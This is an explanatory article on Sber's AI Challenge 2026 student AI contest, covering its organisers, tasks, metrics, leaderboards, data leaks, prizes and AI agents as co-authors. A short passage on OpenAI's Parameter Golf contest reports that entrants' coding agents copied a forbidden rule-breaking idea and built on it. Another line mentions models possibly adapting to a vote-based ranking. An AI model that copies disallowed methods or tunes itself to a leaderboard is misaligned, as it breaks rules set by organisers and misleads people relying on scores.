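# AI Challenge 2026: the international student contest in artificial intelligence and its Moscow awards

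## What happened in Moscow in November 2026, and who runs the contest?

AI Challenge is a yearly international contest in artificial intelligence (AI) for school and university students. Sber, a Russian bank and technology company, has run it since 2021 together with the AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies. Each entrant or team picks one of ten problems set by companies, such as telling well-founded complaints from unfounded ones or finding defects in 3D models, and builds a program to solve it. The winners of the 2026 contest received their awards in Moscow in late November at AI Journey, Sber's yearly AI conference.

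AI Challenge 2026 drew 16,000 students from 95 countries, and 12 teams and 16 individual entrants won, according to the Nizhny Novgorod news site В городе N (*Нижегородцы приняли участие в конкурсе AI Challenge 2026*, 2026). *Таланты со всего мира. В Москве наградили победителей AI Challenge 2026* (Девятова, 2026) reports a prize fund of 15.6 million rubles, the sum the organisers had announced in May (AI Alliance Russia, *Real-world case studies, fierce competition, and young AI talent*, 2026). Teams have two to four members, according to a promotional text for the contest (Фонтанка.ру, *Шанс для молодых IT-талантов*, 2026), so at most 64 people won, or one in 250 entrants.

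Many Russian outlets report these numbers, but they share a press release, so their agreement is weaker support than independent reports would be. The count of participants is Sber's own. АПИ-Урал's *Школьники из Свердловской области стали победителями конкурса по искусственному интеллекту AI Challenge* gives the same 16,000 participants and 95 countries, and credits its report to the press centre of Sberbank's Ural branch. Учительская газета's *16 тысяч школьников и студентов из 95 стран* (2026) opens with almost the same sentence as the Nizhny Novgorod report.

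The ceremony most likely took place on Saturday, 28 November. AI Journey ran from 26 to 28 November, and Учительская газета published the results at 17:37 on the last day. Осипов (2026) had summed up the previous day in *AI Journey. Итог дня* under a headline about prizes for teachers, "sovereign AI" and a robot ballet, with no mention of the student contest. The ceremony was probably not on the opening day either, because the organisers had promised finalists a ceremony in person and the conference admitted registered visitors only on 27 and 28 November. Life.ru's *Путин приехал на ежегодную конференцию «Сбера» по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) places the conference at Sber's headquarters. The Nizhny Novgorod report does not name the hall or the people who presented the prizes. In it, Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, said that Sber had wanted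 an international venue where students could work on real problems.

### The organisers

Sber is the brand name of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled and headed by Herman Gref. It has built GigaChat, an AI system that answers questions and writes text. In 2025 Sber and its partners published 440 scientific papers, and the bank obtained more than 100 patents, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026). Sber also works on robots, and before the conference Gref told President Vladimir Putin that it would show new humanoid robots there, according to Кашеварова's *Путин примет участие в конференции "Сбера" по ИИ* (2026). Sber is both organiser and customer in AI Challenge, since its AI and healthcare units set some of the tasks.

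The AI Alliance goes back to November 2019, when Gref announced it at that year's AI Journey. TASS listed six founders: Sberbank, the search company Yandex, the internet group Mail.ru (now VK), the oil company Gazprom Neft, the mobile operator MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, which is the state's sovereign wealth fund. The membership has since spread well beyond technology. AI Alliance Russia's *An AI textbook for schools published by the AI Alliance* (2026) adds, among others:

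- Sibur (petrochemicals)
- Uralchem (fertilisers)
- Rusagro (farming and food)
- Severstal (steel)
- Samolet (housing)
- T-Bank (banking)

The telecoms company Rostelecom, which set one of the 2026 tasks, chairs the Alliance's club for telecoms and IT firms, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance and ICT Companies Join Forces to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026). The Alliance's mixed membership probably explains why the contest has tasks about both errors in descriptions of flats and weaknesses in software.

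Kirill Bulatov, who headed the Alliance in 2020, told TASS in an interview kept on AI Alliance Russia's website that the Alliance is funded by its members and takes no money from the state. But two of its founders, Sberbank and the investment fund, are themselves state-controlled. AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption* (2026) reports Vedyakhin's statement in July 2026 that the Alliance had played an important part in drafting Russia's AI bill and that the heads of its member companies sit on the president's AI task force. The Alliance's chief executive, Valeria Vorobyova, came from the Ministry of Economic Development, where she oversaw the national AI strategy.

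Education is another large part of the Alliance's work, and AI Challenge is one of its projects in this area. With the publisher Prosveshchenie, the Alliance produced Russia's first school textbooks on AI, for grades 5 to 9, which schools could use from September 2026. It also rates universities on how well they teach AI and helps train the Russian team for the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a yearly contest between national teams of secondary-school students.

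The contest's two organisers, Sber and the Alliance, are linked through Vedyakhin, the Sberbank executive who speaks for AI Challenge and also chairs the Alliance's supervisory board. When both publish the same figure about the contest, they are not two independent sources for it.

AI Journey, the conference where the awards took place, is also Sber's. The 2026 conference was the eleventh, according to Ведомости's *Путин принимает участие в конференции AI Journey* (2026). Актуальные комментарии's *Международная конференция по искусственному интеллекту AI Journey 2026* (2026) lists a day each for society, business and science, with sessions on computing infrastructure, basic research and the use of AI in industry, finance, medicine and government. If the student awards were on 28 November, they fell on the science day. In AI Alliance Russia's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high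 school team* (2026), Vedyakhin calls AI Journey Russia's largest international conference on AI. That is the host's description, but the guest list shows that the Russian state considers the event important. Putin spoke at the plenary session on 26 November, as Коммерсантъ's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026) reported, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan was the main guest. Putin's spokesman said that Putin takes part every year.

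AI Challenge is one of several prizes with easily confused names that are announced at the same conference. The AI Journey Contest is a separate competition, in which a developer from Moscow's Higher School of Economics took prizes in 2026, according to Ведомости's *Разработчик НИУ ВШЭ занял призовые места в международном конкурсе AI Journey Contest* (2026). The national prize "Leaders of Artificial Intelligence" is also separate, and went on 27 November to AI systems already in use. mskagency.ru's *Две московские разработки победили в премии «Лидеры искусственного интеллекта»* reported that one of them was a service that finds gaps in Moscow pupils' knowledge.

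### Models, data and agents

The tasks of AI Challenge make little sense without a few technical ideas, and a single example is enough to explain them. Imagine a social network whose users send in thousands of complaints a day about other people's posts. Some complaints are justified and others are not, and the company wants a program to sort them. (VK set a task of this kind in 2026.)

A programmer could write a rule by hand that passes any complaint containing the word "fraud" to a moderator. That rule would miss a complaint such as "I paid and nothing ever came", which describes a fraud without using the word. In *machine learning*, the programmer instead supplies past complaints with the right answers, and a procedure works out a rule that fits them. Even the youngest entrants in AI Challenge, children up to 13, need to know the basics of machine learning and of the programming language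 Python, according to AI Alliance Russia.

The rule that comes out is a *model*. In a simple case it is a formula with a few adjustable numbers, its parameters. Say the program knows two things about each complaint: *r*, how many other users have reported the same post, and *s*, the share of this person's earlier complaints that moderators rejected. The model might compute

score = *a* × *r* − *b* × *s*

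and answer "justified" whenever the score is above zero. Training means finding good values for *a* and *b*. Suppose both start at 1, and a complaint arrives with three other reports (*r* = 3) from a user who has been wrong half the time (*s* = 0.5). The score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the model answers "justified". If the moderators had in fact rejected this complaint, the procedure shifts the parameters a little so as to shrink the error, then goes on to the next example. After many passes it might settle on *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 4. The same complaint now scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the model rejects it, as the moderators did.

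The *training data* are the examples that the procedure learns from. The *test data* are other examples, which the model has not seen, used to check whether it has learned anything useful. With 10,000 old complaints, the company might train on 8,000 and hold back 2,000. Testing on the training data would not be enough, because a program could get every answer right by storing the 8,000 complaints with their verdicts. If that program answered "unjustified" to everything else, and 30% of the test complaints were justified, it would get 1,400 of the 2,000 right but miss all 600 justified complaints. The same split allows a contest to be scored automatically, since entrants train on examples with answers while the organisers withhold the answers to the test examples.

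So far the model has not used the text of the complaint. Its formula needs numbers, so the text usually goes through an *encoder* first, a program that turns a text or a picture into a long list of numbers. A past AI Challenge entrant, quoted by ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, explained how his team used encoders in a search tool for texts, images and 3D objects. The team trained them to produce similar lists for a photograph and a description of the same object, and different lists for different objects. An encoder for complaints would ideally produce similar lists for "this seller is a fraud" and "I paid and nothing ever came". Encoders today are usually neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple formulas similar to the one above, with each layer working on the results of the previous one. Machine learning with many such layers is called deep learning.

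A *language model* is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, mostly by having it predict the next piece of a text from what came before, and then train it further to follow instructions. The toy formula has two parameters, while T-Bank's language models T-Lite and T-Pro 2.1 have 7 billion and 32 billion, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026). Sber's GigaChat is also a language model.

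The social network can give a language model the site's rules and the text of a complaint and ask whether the complaint is justified, instead of training its own model. The company may then need no training examples, but it still needs test data, because a fluent answer can be wrong and the only way to find out how often is to compare the model's answers with the moderators' verdicts. Two versions of the instruction that look equivalent to a person can also lead to different verdicts on the same complaint.

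An *AI agent* also takes actions. It is typically a language model that can call on other programs, known as tools. Given a complaint, the model might first request the post itself. The surrounding software fetches the post and adds it to the model's input. The model may then request the seller's history, and after that hide the post and write to both users. AI Alliance Russia is referring to this loop of requests and results when it describes agents as able to carry out multi-step tasks independently.

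An agent's mistakes also do more harm. If a model only sorts complaints, a moderator may still find one that it misfiled, but an agent that misjudges a complaint has already hidden the post. Companies still let agents make bigger decisions. Late in 2025, Sber made a loan to a company using only software from application to decision, the first such loan at the bank, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Alexander Vedyakhin*, which adds that the cost of an error is many times higher in lending.

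## How does the contest work, and how are entries judged?

Each entrant in AI Challenge competes in one of three categories, which differ in age limit, required skills and prize money. AI Alliance Russia published the 2026 age limits and required skills in its launch announcement, and a Sberbank advertisement on the news site АПИ-Урал listed the prize money.

| Category | Oldest age allowed | Track | Required skills | Prizes (rubles) |
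|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 13 | individual | basics of Python and of classical machine learning | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| School Students | 18 | individual or team | using AI, confident programming, machine learning, basics of deep learning | 150,000 to 1 million |
| University Students | 25 | individual or team | strong knowledge of AI and classical machine learning | 300,000 to 1.5 million |

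"Classical" machine learning here means the older methods that don't use many-layered neural networks. Teams have two to four members, but Beginners always work alone.

The two older categories overlap slightly. Russian colleges teach trades and professions, and many of their students are under 18. The launch announcement lists college students under both School Students and University Students, so a 17-year-old at a college seems to fit either. The entrant's status at registration probably decides the category. Diniyar Murtashin, a winner in 2025, was at school in Sterlitamak when he registered, and ITMO reports that he won as a School Student although he had since become a first-year at the university. First-years in the University Students category compete against people who already work in the field. Ivan Kiselev, who took part in 2026, is 24, studies for a master's degree at Innopolis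 University and told В городе N that he already solves real business problems in his job.

Entrants choose one task from those set for their category, so most of the contest's ten tasks are closed to any given person. Фонтанка.ру lists two tasks for Beginners, four for School Students and, if the companies MWS AI and VisionLabs set one jointly, four for University Students, which matches the total of ten that Sber advertises. A 12-year-old could therefore choose either of two tasks: sorting citizens' enquiries for Rostelecom or building a maths teacher's assistant for T-Bank, but not the task on 3D models.

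### From registration to the final

The contest opened with a qualifying round, from 1 June to 15 September 2026, in which entrants solved short problems on their own and looked for teammates. The problems were compulsory in all categories, according to Astana Hub, a technology park in Kazakhstan that advertised the contest there. Dmitry Chekhlov, a 16-year-old from Novosibirsk, failed to pass this round on his first attempt two years earlier, according to Фонтанка.ру.

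Individuals and teams worked on their chosen company task during the main stage, which ran from 1 July to 17 September, alongside most of the qualifying round. A student who qualified in June had 79 days for the task. Registration stayed open until 15 September, so someone who joined late could have had as little as two days. The timetable then leaves 24 days before the final, presumably for checking solutions and choosing finalists. The organisers' announcements do not give the number of finalists or the score needed to reach the final.

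In the final, from 12 to 26 October, the finalists received a harder version of the same task and improved their solutions. Astana Hub and AI Alliance Russia write that finalists turn their solution into a product prototype. В городе N and Фонтанка.ру write that only teams do this, while individual entrants concentrate on the machine-learning problem. The second version is more likely to be right because it accounts for the difference between the tracks. In the complaint-sorting task, an individual might submit a program that reads a file of complaints and writes out a file of verdicts. A team would also need something a moderator could use, such as a page that shows each complaint next to the model's verdict.

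Entrants did all this remotely. Diana Komarova, a School Students finalist or winner in 2025, said in the launch announcement that she was travelling during the final stage and worked on her laptop whenever she had a free moment.

### The leaderboard and the hidden test

Entrants upload their solutions, which software first scores by comparing their answers with the correct ones. The score decides the entrant's place on the leaderboard, and entrants can then improve the solution and upload it again. By Sber's count, they uploaded more than 44,000 solutions in 2026, an average of fewer than three per participant. Some of the 16,000 participants may have registered and uploaded nothing, though, while others kept going for weeks. Georgy Bogdanov, who competed as a Beginner in 2025, said that entrants had "enough attempts" to reach a good result by trial and error.

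A formula called the *metric* determines the score, and the choice of metric can change who wins. In the earlier example, 1,400 of the 2,000 test complaints are unjustified, so a program that rejects every complaint has an accuracy of 70%, though it is useless. If the metric averages the success rates on the two kinds of complaint, that program scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A program that recognises 500 of the 600 justified complaints and 1,200 of the 1,400 unjustified ones scores about 85% by either metric. Entrants who know the metric will tune their programs to it, so a company that picks the wrong metric gets a program tuned to the wrong goal.

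Withholding the test answers stops entrants from copying them, but entrants who can upload many times can still learn a little about the answers from each score. The simplest method is to change the verdict on one complaint and upload again. If the score rises, the new verdict is right. With unlimited uploads and exact scores, an entrant could work out the whole answer sheet in 2,000 such steps.

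Honest entrants run into a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the test has 1,000 complaints, and a team has made 50 versions of its program, each of which would be right 80% of the time in the long run. On these particular complaints the scores will scatter around 80% by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

The best of 50 such scores is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The team can expect a best score of nearly 83%, even though none of its versions is better than the others. On new complaints, the chosen version will drop back to about 80%. This calculation assumes that the versions make their mistakes independently. Versions of one program tend to fail on the same examples, so the real effect would be smaller. At the top of a leaderboard, where rivals may be a fraction of a point apart, even a small effect can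 determine the ranking.

Organisers of such contests usually limit the number of uploads and keep a second test set, which they use only once, after uploading has closed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* also explains that AI systems cannot memorise the video games in its contest because a separate set is kept secret. The makers of commercial AI models face the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research suggesting that a model's place on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, may partly reflect adaptation to that platform. Sber's and the AI Alliance's announcements for AI Challenge mention neither a second test set nor a limit on uploads. The harder version of the task in the final might partly serve the same purpose as a second test set, if it comes with new test data.

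In one 2026 task, Kiselev's team had to help a language model handle information security problems, such as finding weaknesses in program code. The organisers did not reveal the test questions or which model they would use, and the team had only a few sample problems. Because the team could not test hundreds of phrasings to find the one that best suited that model, it had to look for instructions and tools that would help any model. Kiselev found this difficult and exciting.

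A hidden test can still miss data leakage, which occurs when the company's data contain a clue that would be unavailable in real use. The hidden examples probably contain the same clue, so a program that relies on it will score very well. Only a person who looks at how the program reaches its answers will notice. Egor Pokroev, who came third among individual School Students in 2026, found such a leak in VK's task on complaints, according to АПИ-Урал.

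### Running the program again

In 2025, the organisers reran entrants' solutions and banned anyone whose metrics they could not reproduce, even if they were first on the leaderboard and had a perfect presentation. Murtashin, who won his category with a model that estimates which colour counts as white in a photograph, told ITMO that the hardest part was "bitwise reproducibility".

Bitwise reproducibility means that a second run gives the same output as the first, down to the last binary digit. This takes work in machine learning because training usually begins with random parameters and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs produce different models unless the programmer fixes the starting point of the random-number generator. Updates to the program's software libraries can also change the result.

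A third cause, harder to spot, is that computers round off fractions, so the order of an addition can change the result. In the standard number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors, the chips usually used to train neural networks, split a long sum among many small units and may add up the parts in a different order each time. Training consists of a very large number of such sums, each building on earlier ones, so a difference in the sixteenth digit, harmless by itself, can grow until the model classifies a complaint near the dividing line differently. Programmers can force a fixed order, but this often makes training slower.

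Somebody with a few free days could read 2,000 test complaints, decide each one by hand and upload the verdicts, and might well come first without having written a program. Running the code again exposes this, and also shows the company that the program works on a computer other than its author's. A second score within, say, a tenth of a point of the first would be enough for either purpose. Requiring an exact match is stricter and can penalise a student for how a graphics chip behaves, but it leaves nothing to argue about.

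Murtashin spoke only about 2025. The 2026 announcements do not mention the reproducibility rule, so it is unclear whether the organisers kept it in the same strict form.

### The defence before experts

Entrants who get far enough then present their work to experts and answer questions. Russians call this a "defence", as with a thesis. For his defence, Murtashin had to meet a list of criteria and analyse in detail how his model behaved. He spent several days collecting the data and drawing the plots. Kiselev described the 2026 defence as "practically a scientific presentation". His team described its experiments, showed graphs, discussed the results with the organisers and answered their questions.

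The contest had more of these defence sessions in earlier years. In 2024 it had four stages, according to the programme circulated by Dagestan's education ministry. Semi-finalists defended their solutions online, then defended them again in the final, teams in person in Moscow and individual entrants online. Kiselev did not mention whether his 2026 defence was online or in person.

Murtashin's list of criteria shows that the organisers give entrants more detail than they give the press. The launch announcement, the advertisements and the reports on the winners omit the criteria, the names of the experts and how much the defence counts relative to the leaderboard score. The last omission matters most, because the weighting determines whether the best program that passes the check always wins or a good speaker in third place can overtake the leader. If the defence counts for a lot, an outsider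 has no way of telling whether the experts chose well.

### The prizes

The total prize fund was 15.6 million rubles in both 2025 and 2026. Astana Hub puts the 2026 fund at more than 140,000 US dollars. Neither organiser gives a full breakdown in its announcements, but the awards that ITMO reported for 2025 are enough to reconstruct one fairly well.

For the task set by Sber AI, the winning team received 1.5 million rubles and the second team 900,000. For the task set by Sber's health centre, the first prize was also 1.5 million, and the third was 600,000. If both tasks had the same scale, each paid

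1.5 million + 0.9 million + 0.6 million = 3 million rubles.

Other third-placed teams, on tasks from the nuclear company Rosatom and Moscow's Central University, got only 400,000. The members ITMO names were first-year students that autumn and, like Murtashin, had probably registered while still at school. So 400,000 is probably the third prize for teams of School Students.

In 2025 there were ten tasks, 12 winning teams and 18 individual winners. If each task belonged to a single track and had three prizes, there would have been four team tasks (4 × 3 = 12) and six individual tasks (6 × 3 = 18). The simplest arrangement would be two tasks for each of the five combinations of category and track: individual Beginners, and individuals and teams in both older categories.

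On these assumptions, prizes for the two University team tasks totaled 6 million rubles. The top prize for School teams was probably the 1 million rubles that Sber advertised as the School maximum in 2026, since Murtashin, an individual winner, received 500,000. With a third prize of 400,000 and a second prize in between, each School team task paid out 1.8 to 2.4 million, or 3.6 to 4.8 million for the two. Teams therefore received about 9.6 to 10.8 million, roughly two thirds of the fund, which left 4.8 to 6 million for the 18 individuals.

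The advertised ranges fit this remainder. Six Beginners at 50,000 to 100,000 each would receive about half a million in total. Six individual School Students, at 150,000 to 500,000 each, would receive around 2 million. That would leave between 2 and 4 million for the six individual University Students, an average of about 330,000 to 670,000 each, which is above the smallest prize advertised in their category, 300,000. A plausible set of prizes therefore adds up to 15.6 million, although the second prizes in several groups remain guesses.

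The 2026 contest had the same fund and again 12 winning teams, which suggests that Sber kept the scheme. But it had 16 individual winners, two fewer than the scheme requires. Either the organisers held back two prizes and paid out less than 15.6 million, or they divided the money differently. The size of the fund doesn't show which, because the organisers set it before there were any winners.

Team members have to share their prize. If a four-person University team won 1.5 million rubles and split it equally, each member would get 375,000, less than Murtashin won alone as a School Student. Each member of a pair would get 750,000.

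### When an AI agent can write the code

The contest's checks establish that a program works and that its results are genuine, but not who wrote it. By 2026, the author could easily be an AI agent. An agent can read a task, write a training program, look at the score, change something and try again. Automatic scoring suits this process well because the agent can see on the leaderboard whether each attempt has made progress.

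The organisers' announcements contain no rule against such help. To enter, School Students must "be able to use AI", which might mean using coding assistants or simply working with AI models as a developer does. The detailed rules for entrants may be more specific. Under its 2025 contest rules, IOAI, the olympiad for which AI Challenge winners can train, has participants swear at its ceremony to compete honestly and to collaborate "ethically with AI" (IOAI, 2025).

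AI systems already do better than nearly all students at short programming problems with exact answers. The testing company Vals AI gave current models 18 problems from three years of a school informatics olympiad, and both Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Gemini 4 Argon solved all the 2026 problems, which came out after these models were trained, so memorization does not explain the result. AI Challenge gives students weeks to work with messy company data on tasks that have no perfect answer, so the result does not carry over directly.

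A contest that OpenAI ran for machine-learning enthusiasts is a closer comparison. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes eight weeks in which more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries. They had to train the best language model they could within ten minutes, with model and code together no larger than 16 megabytes. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents. OpenAI found that agents let more people take part and made it easier to try unusual ideas, but that many entries were small changes to whichever entry was then leading. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually high score, other people's agents sometimes copied the forbidden idea and built on it. On some days hundreds of entries arrived, more than the staff could read, so OpenAI built an AI tool to pick out the ones that needed human attention. OpenAI still independently reproduced every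 entry on its main leaderboard.

Some of these problems arose because OpenAI's entrants submitted their code in public. AI Challenge is less exposed to copying if its entrants cannot see each other's programs. Both contests have the same problem with authorship, but OpenAI had less reason to worry about it. OpenAI wanted good ideas and promising recruits, whereas AI Challenge awards prizes to children for what they have learned.

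### The olympiad's track for AI systems

In 2026 IOAI set out to measure directly how well AI systems solve problems written for students. Its AI Models Track was to run remotely on 4 and 6 August, using the same problems that students faced on those days in their two individual rounds in Astana. Under IOAI's published rules, each AI system had six hours a day for three problems and could submit up to 50 solutions per problem. The submitted code ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, with the same kind of hardware for every entry.

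IOAI kept human involvement to a minimum. According to the Q&A on its *AI Model Track* page, a human could start the system with a short instruction that IOAI supplied, restart it with another if it stopped, and repair a failed connection, but could not correct or improve the answers. The organisations behind the systems also had to declare which tools each system had used and how much the run had cost. Within 30 minutes of the end of each day, the system itself had to write a short technical report on every problem.

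Results were due around 20 September, about six weeks after the olympiad. IOAI does not appear to have published any by early December, and it is unclear how many organisations took part. Before registration closed, IOAI wrote that several major AI laboratories had expressed interest. Safin's August news report in *IOAI 2026* covers the students' medals and the robotics prizes but not the AI track.

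If the ranking is published, it will show only how the AI systems compare with one another. IOAI scores each system relative to the best AI system on the same problem and releases only its percentile among the AI entrants. A system could therefore win a gold medal while losing to half the students. IOAI reserved any comparison with the students for itself. Organisations could also choose to appear under a pseudonym after seeing their scores, so a laboratory with a poor result could hide its name. The problems themselves may be more useful than the ranking. IOAI promised to release them with their data within six weeks, and anyone could then run an AI system on them and compare its scores with the students'.

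### What a defence can test

Even without those results, it is reasonable to assume a good agent can produce a respectable entry for at least some of the AI Challenge tasks. If so, a place on the leaderboard shows that a student and some tools together made a program that works on unseen data. That may be all that matters to VK or Sber, since their own developers use the same tools. But the score has become a much weaker measure of what a 15-year-old understands.

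The defence is the contest's best way to check whether students did the thinking themselves, provided that the experts ask good questions. The prepared part proves little, because an agent can draw the graphs and write the talk. IOAI even required its AI entrants to explain their solutions in writing. Answers given on the spot are harder to fake. An expert can ask why the team dropped its second experiment, which complaints the model still gets wrong, or what would happen to the score if VK changed its rules next month. A student who did the thinking will usually have an answer, even if an agent typed every line, while one who merely passed on the agent's work will struggle after the second or third question. Pokroev's discovery of the leak in VK's data suits this kind of questioning, since he would have to explain what made him suspicious and how he confirmed it.

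A diligent student can still prepare for the defence by having an AI system explain the whole solution and rehearsing likely questions, though the student will learn a good deal about it in the process. In an online defence, somebody could read answers off a second screen, which is a reason to meet in person, as the teams did in 2024. The defence also comes too late to protect everyone, because only entrants who have done well reach it, and the earlier selection rests largely on scores from unsupervised work. A 14-year-old who wrote every line alone and narrowly missed the final may have lost the place to someone who left an AI agent running all night, and the experts would never meet that student or see the problem.

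## What did the tasks on complaints, images and 3D models ask for?

The ten tasks of 2026 ranged from sorting citizens' enquiries to speeding up quantum algorithms. В городе N published short briefs for all of them in a Sberbank advertisement on 1 July, and the table is based on those briefs. Names in quotation marks are the organisers', and the other entries are descriptions.

| Task | Set by | Category | What goes in | What comes out |
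|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital Reception Office" | Rostelecom | Beginners | a citizen's enquiry | its topic, the key facts and the right specialist |
| Maths teacher's assistant | T-Bank and T-Education | Beginners | a pupil's written work | the mistakes, with explanations |
| "Validator" | VK | School Students | a user's complaint | an estimate of whether it is justified |
| Floor-plan check | DOM.RF Technologies | School Students | a flat's floor plan and its listing | the flat's area and any mismatch |
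| Image restoration | Central University | School Students | fragments of a damaged picture | the original picture |
| "Optimising LLM context for assessing medical protocols" | Sber's health centre | School Students | clinical guidelines and a medical document | the guidance needed to check the document |
| "3D MeshQualityControl" | Sber AI | University Students | a 3D model | its defects |
| Cybersecurity agent | AIRI, a research institute | University Students | a security problem, such as faulty code | the weakness, found or repaired |
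| Faster quantum algorithms | Russian Quantum Center | University Students | a problem for a quantum algorithm | a quicker way to run the algorithm |
| Detection of AI edits | MWS AI and VisionLabs | University Students | a picture | whether AI has altered it |

The briefs are only a sentence or two long, so some of these inputs and outputs are inferences. The Russian Quantum Center's brief is the vaguest. Many quantum algorithms have adjustable settings, and an ordinary computer searches for good ones by running the quantum processor repeatedly. The Center may have wanted a model that predicts good settings in advance, which would avoid many of those runs.

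The advertisement uses the word "teams" for the tasks from AIRI, Sber's health centre and Central University. Entrants are known to have won prizes on their own for "Validator" and "3D MeshQualityControl", which also fits a pattern of each task belonging to a single track. В городе N reports that those two tasks and the medical one drew the most solutions, but gives no figures for each. A high count doesn't necessarily mean that many students chose a task, since one entrant can upload dozens of times.

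None of the briefs names a metric, so the metrics discussed below are the usual ones for each kind of problem. The leaderboards may have used others.

### "Validator": which complaints are justified?

VK wanted a model that makes a first estimate of whether a user's complaint is valid, so that moderators can clear the queue faster and focus on the reports that need them. Egor Pokroev, who chose the task because it seemed one of the most interesting in practical terms, told АПИ-Урал that entrants worked with real data sets.

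Suppose that 1,000 complaints arrive and only 100 are justified. A program flags 120 of them as justified and is right about 80. It has then missed 20 justified complaints, flagged 40 unjustified ones and correctly left 860 alone. Its accuracy is

(80 + 860) / 1,000 = 94%.

But accuracy is again misleading, because a program that rejects every complaint gets the 900 easy rejections right and scores 90%, even though it misses all 100 cases that VK cares about.

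Two other measures ignore the easy rejections. *Precision* is the share of flagged complaints that are justified, here 80 / 120 ≈ 0.67. *Recall* is the share of justified complaints that the program flags, 80 / 100 = 0.80. Either one alone is easy to cheat. Flagging every complaint gives perfect recall, and flagging only the single most blatant one will probably give perfect precision. The *F1 score* combines them:

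F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73.

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, and the ordinary average of those is a respectable 0.55, while the F1 score is only 0.18. Here are four programs on the same 1,000 complaints:

| Program | Flagged | Of these, justified | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
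|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 120 | 80 | 94% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| A more suspicious one | 280 | 95 | 81% | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Flags everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | none | 0 | 0 |

The first program clearly has the best F1 score. VK might still prefer the second, which misses five justified complaints instead of 20, even though moderators would have to read 160 more complaints. The extra reading is probably worthwhile if some of the missed complaints concern threats of violence. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but there is no mathematical reason why a social network should.

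The first two rows could come from the same model. Most models give each complaint a number between 0 and 1, and the entrant chooses the cut-off above which a complaint counts as justified. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, flags more complaints, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. An entrant who knows the metric is F1 can try a hundred cut-offs on held-back training examples and keep the one that scores best. This takes a few lines of code and sometimes raises the score more than a week of work on the model would.

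Pokroev has not published his model. A standard approach to this kind of problem first turns each complaint into a row of a table. Some columns describe the circumstances, such as how often moderators have rejected the user's earlier complaints, and others hold the numbers that an encoder produces from the text. A method called *gradient boosting* then builds many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the columns ("Have moderators rejected more than half of this user's complaints?") that ends in a number.

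Each tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. Suppose the first tree gives a justified complaint 0.3 when the right answer is 1, an error of 0.7. The second tree learns to predict such errors from the columns, and the program adds a fraction of its prediction, perhaps a tenth, to the first estimate. If the second tree predicts this error exactly, the estimate rises to 0.37. The third tree learns from the errors that remain, and so on for several hundred trees. The small steps help keep any single tree from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Boosted trees are quick to train and often match or outperform neural networks on tables that mix counts, dates and categories.

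### Pokroev's leak

The news agency АПИ-Урал called the data leak that Pokroev found in "Validator" "non-obvious" but did not describe it further. A task built from real complaints could contain a leak because a company's database stores each complaint together with its outcome, and anyone who exports the records for a contest has to remove every trace of that outcome.

If VK's file had a column showing whether the reported post still existed on the day of the export, a program could simply mark a complaint as justified whenever the post was gone. Moderators delete posts after justified complaints, so 95 of the 100 justified complaints might concern a deleted post. Nine of the 900 unjustified ones might too, because the author had taken the post down. The program would flag 104 complaints and be right about 95, for a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.93. The program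 described above, which doesn't use such a column, would rank far lower with its 0.73.

The same rule would be useless once the program was in service. When a complaint arrives, no moderator has acted on it yet and the post is still up, so the program would reject nearly every complaint.

A column like that is fairly obvious, and a careful organiser would remove it, but other leaks are harder to see. If an employee exported the justified complaints first, the row numbers reveal the verdicts. If 30 people reported the same post, and 20 of those complaints went into the training data and ten into the test data, a program can recognise the post and repeat the verdict without learning anything about complaints in general. Even a count of how many users reported a post leaks information about the verdict if it includes reports made after the moderators had decided.

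The usual warning sign is a score that is too good. An entrant can train a model on one column at a time, and if the row number alone predicts the verdict, something is wrong. Another check is to train on older complaints and test on newer ones, keeping all complaints about one post in the same set. The most reliable method, though slow, is to go through the columns by hand and check whether VK would know each value when the complaint comes in.

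An entrant who finds a leak can use it to raise their score, as rivals may already be doing, or give up that advantage by reporting it to the company, which would otherwise reward programs it can't use. АПИ-Урал does not record whether Pokroev used the leak or reported it. If he told VK, his discovery may have been more useful to the company than a slightly better classifier, since the same flaw could spoil any model that VK's own developers train on those records.

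### Defects in 3D models

Sber AI asked University Students for a program that automatically finds errors and defects in digital 3D models, to improve the data used to train AI systems. An AI system that learns to produce 3D objects from thousands of examples will also learn the holes and stray surfaces in them, and nobody can inspect a very large collection by hand. Defects also matter in manufacturing, where the quality of a 3D model directly affects how the finished part is machined, how it fits and how well it works (Tan and Liu, 2026).

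Most 3D models are *triangle meshes*. The file lists points in space, called vertices, and triangles, each of which connects three vertices. Together the triangles form the object's surface, and the inside is empty. A cube's mesh has 8 vertices and 12 triangles, two for each of the six square faces. It has 18 edges, which are the cube's own 12 and a diagonal across each face.

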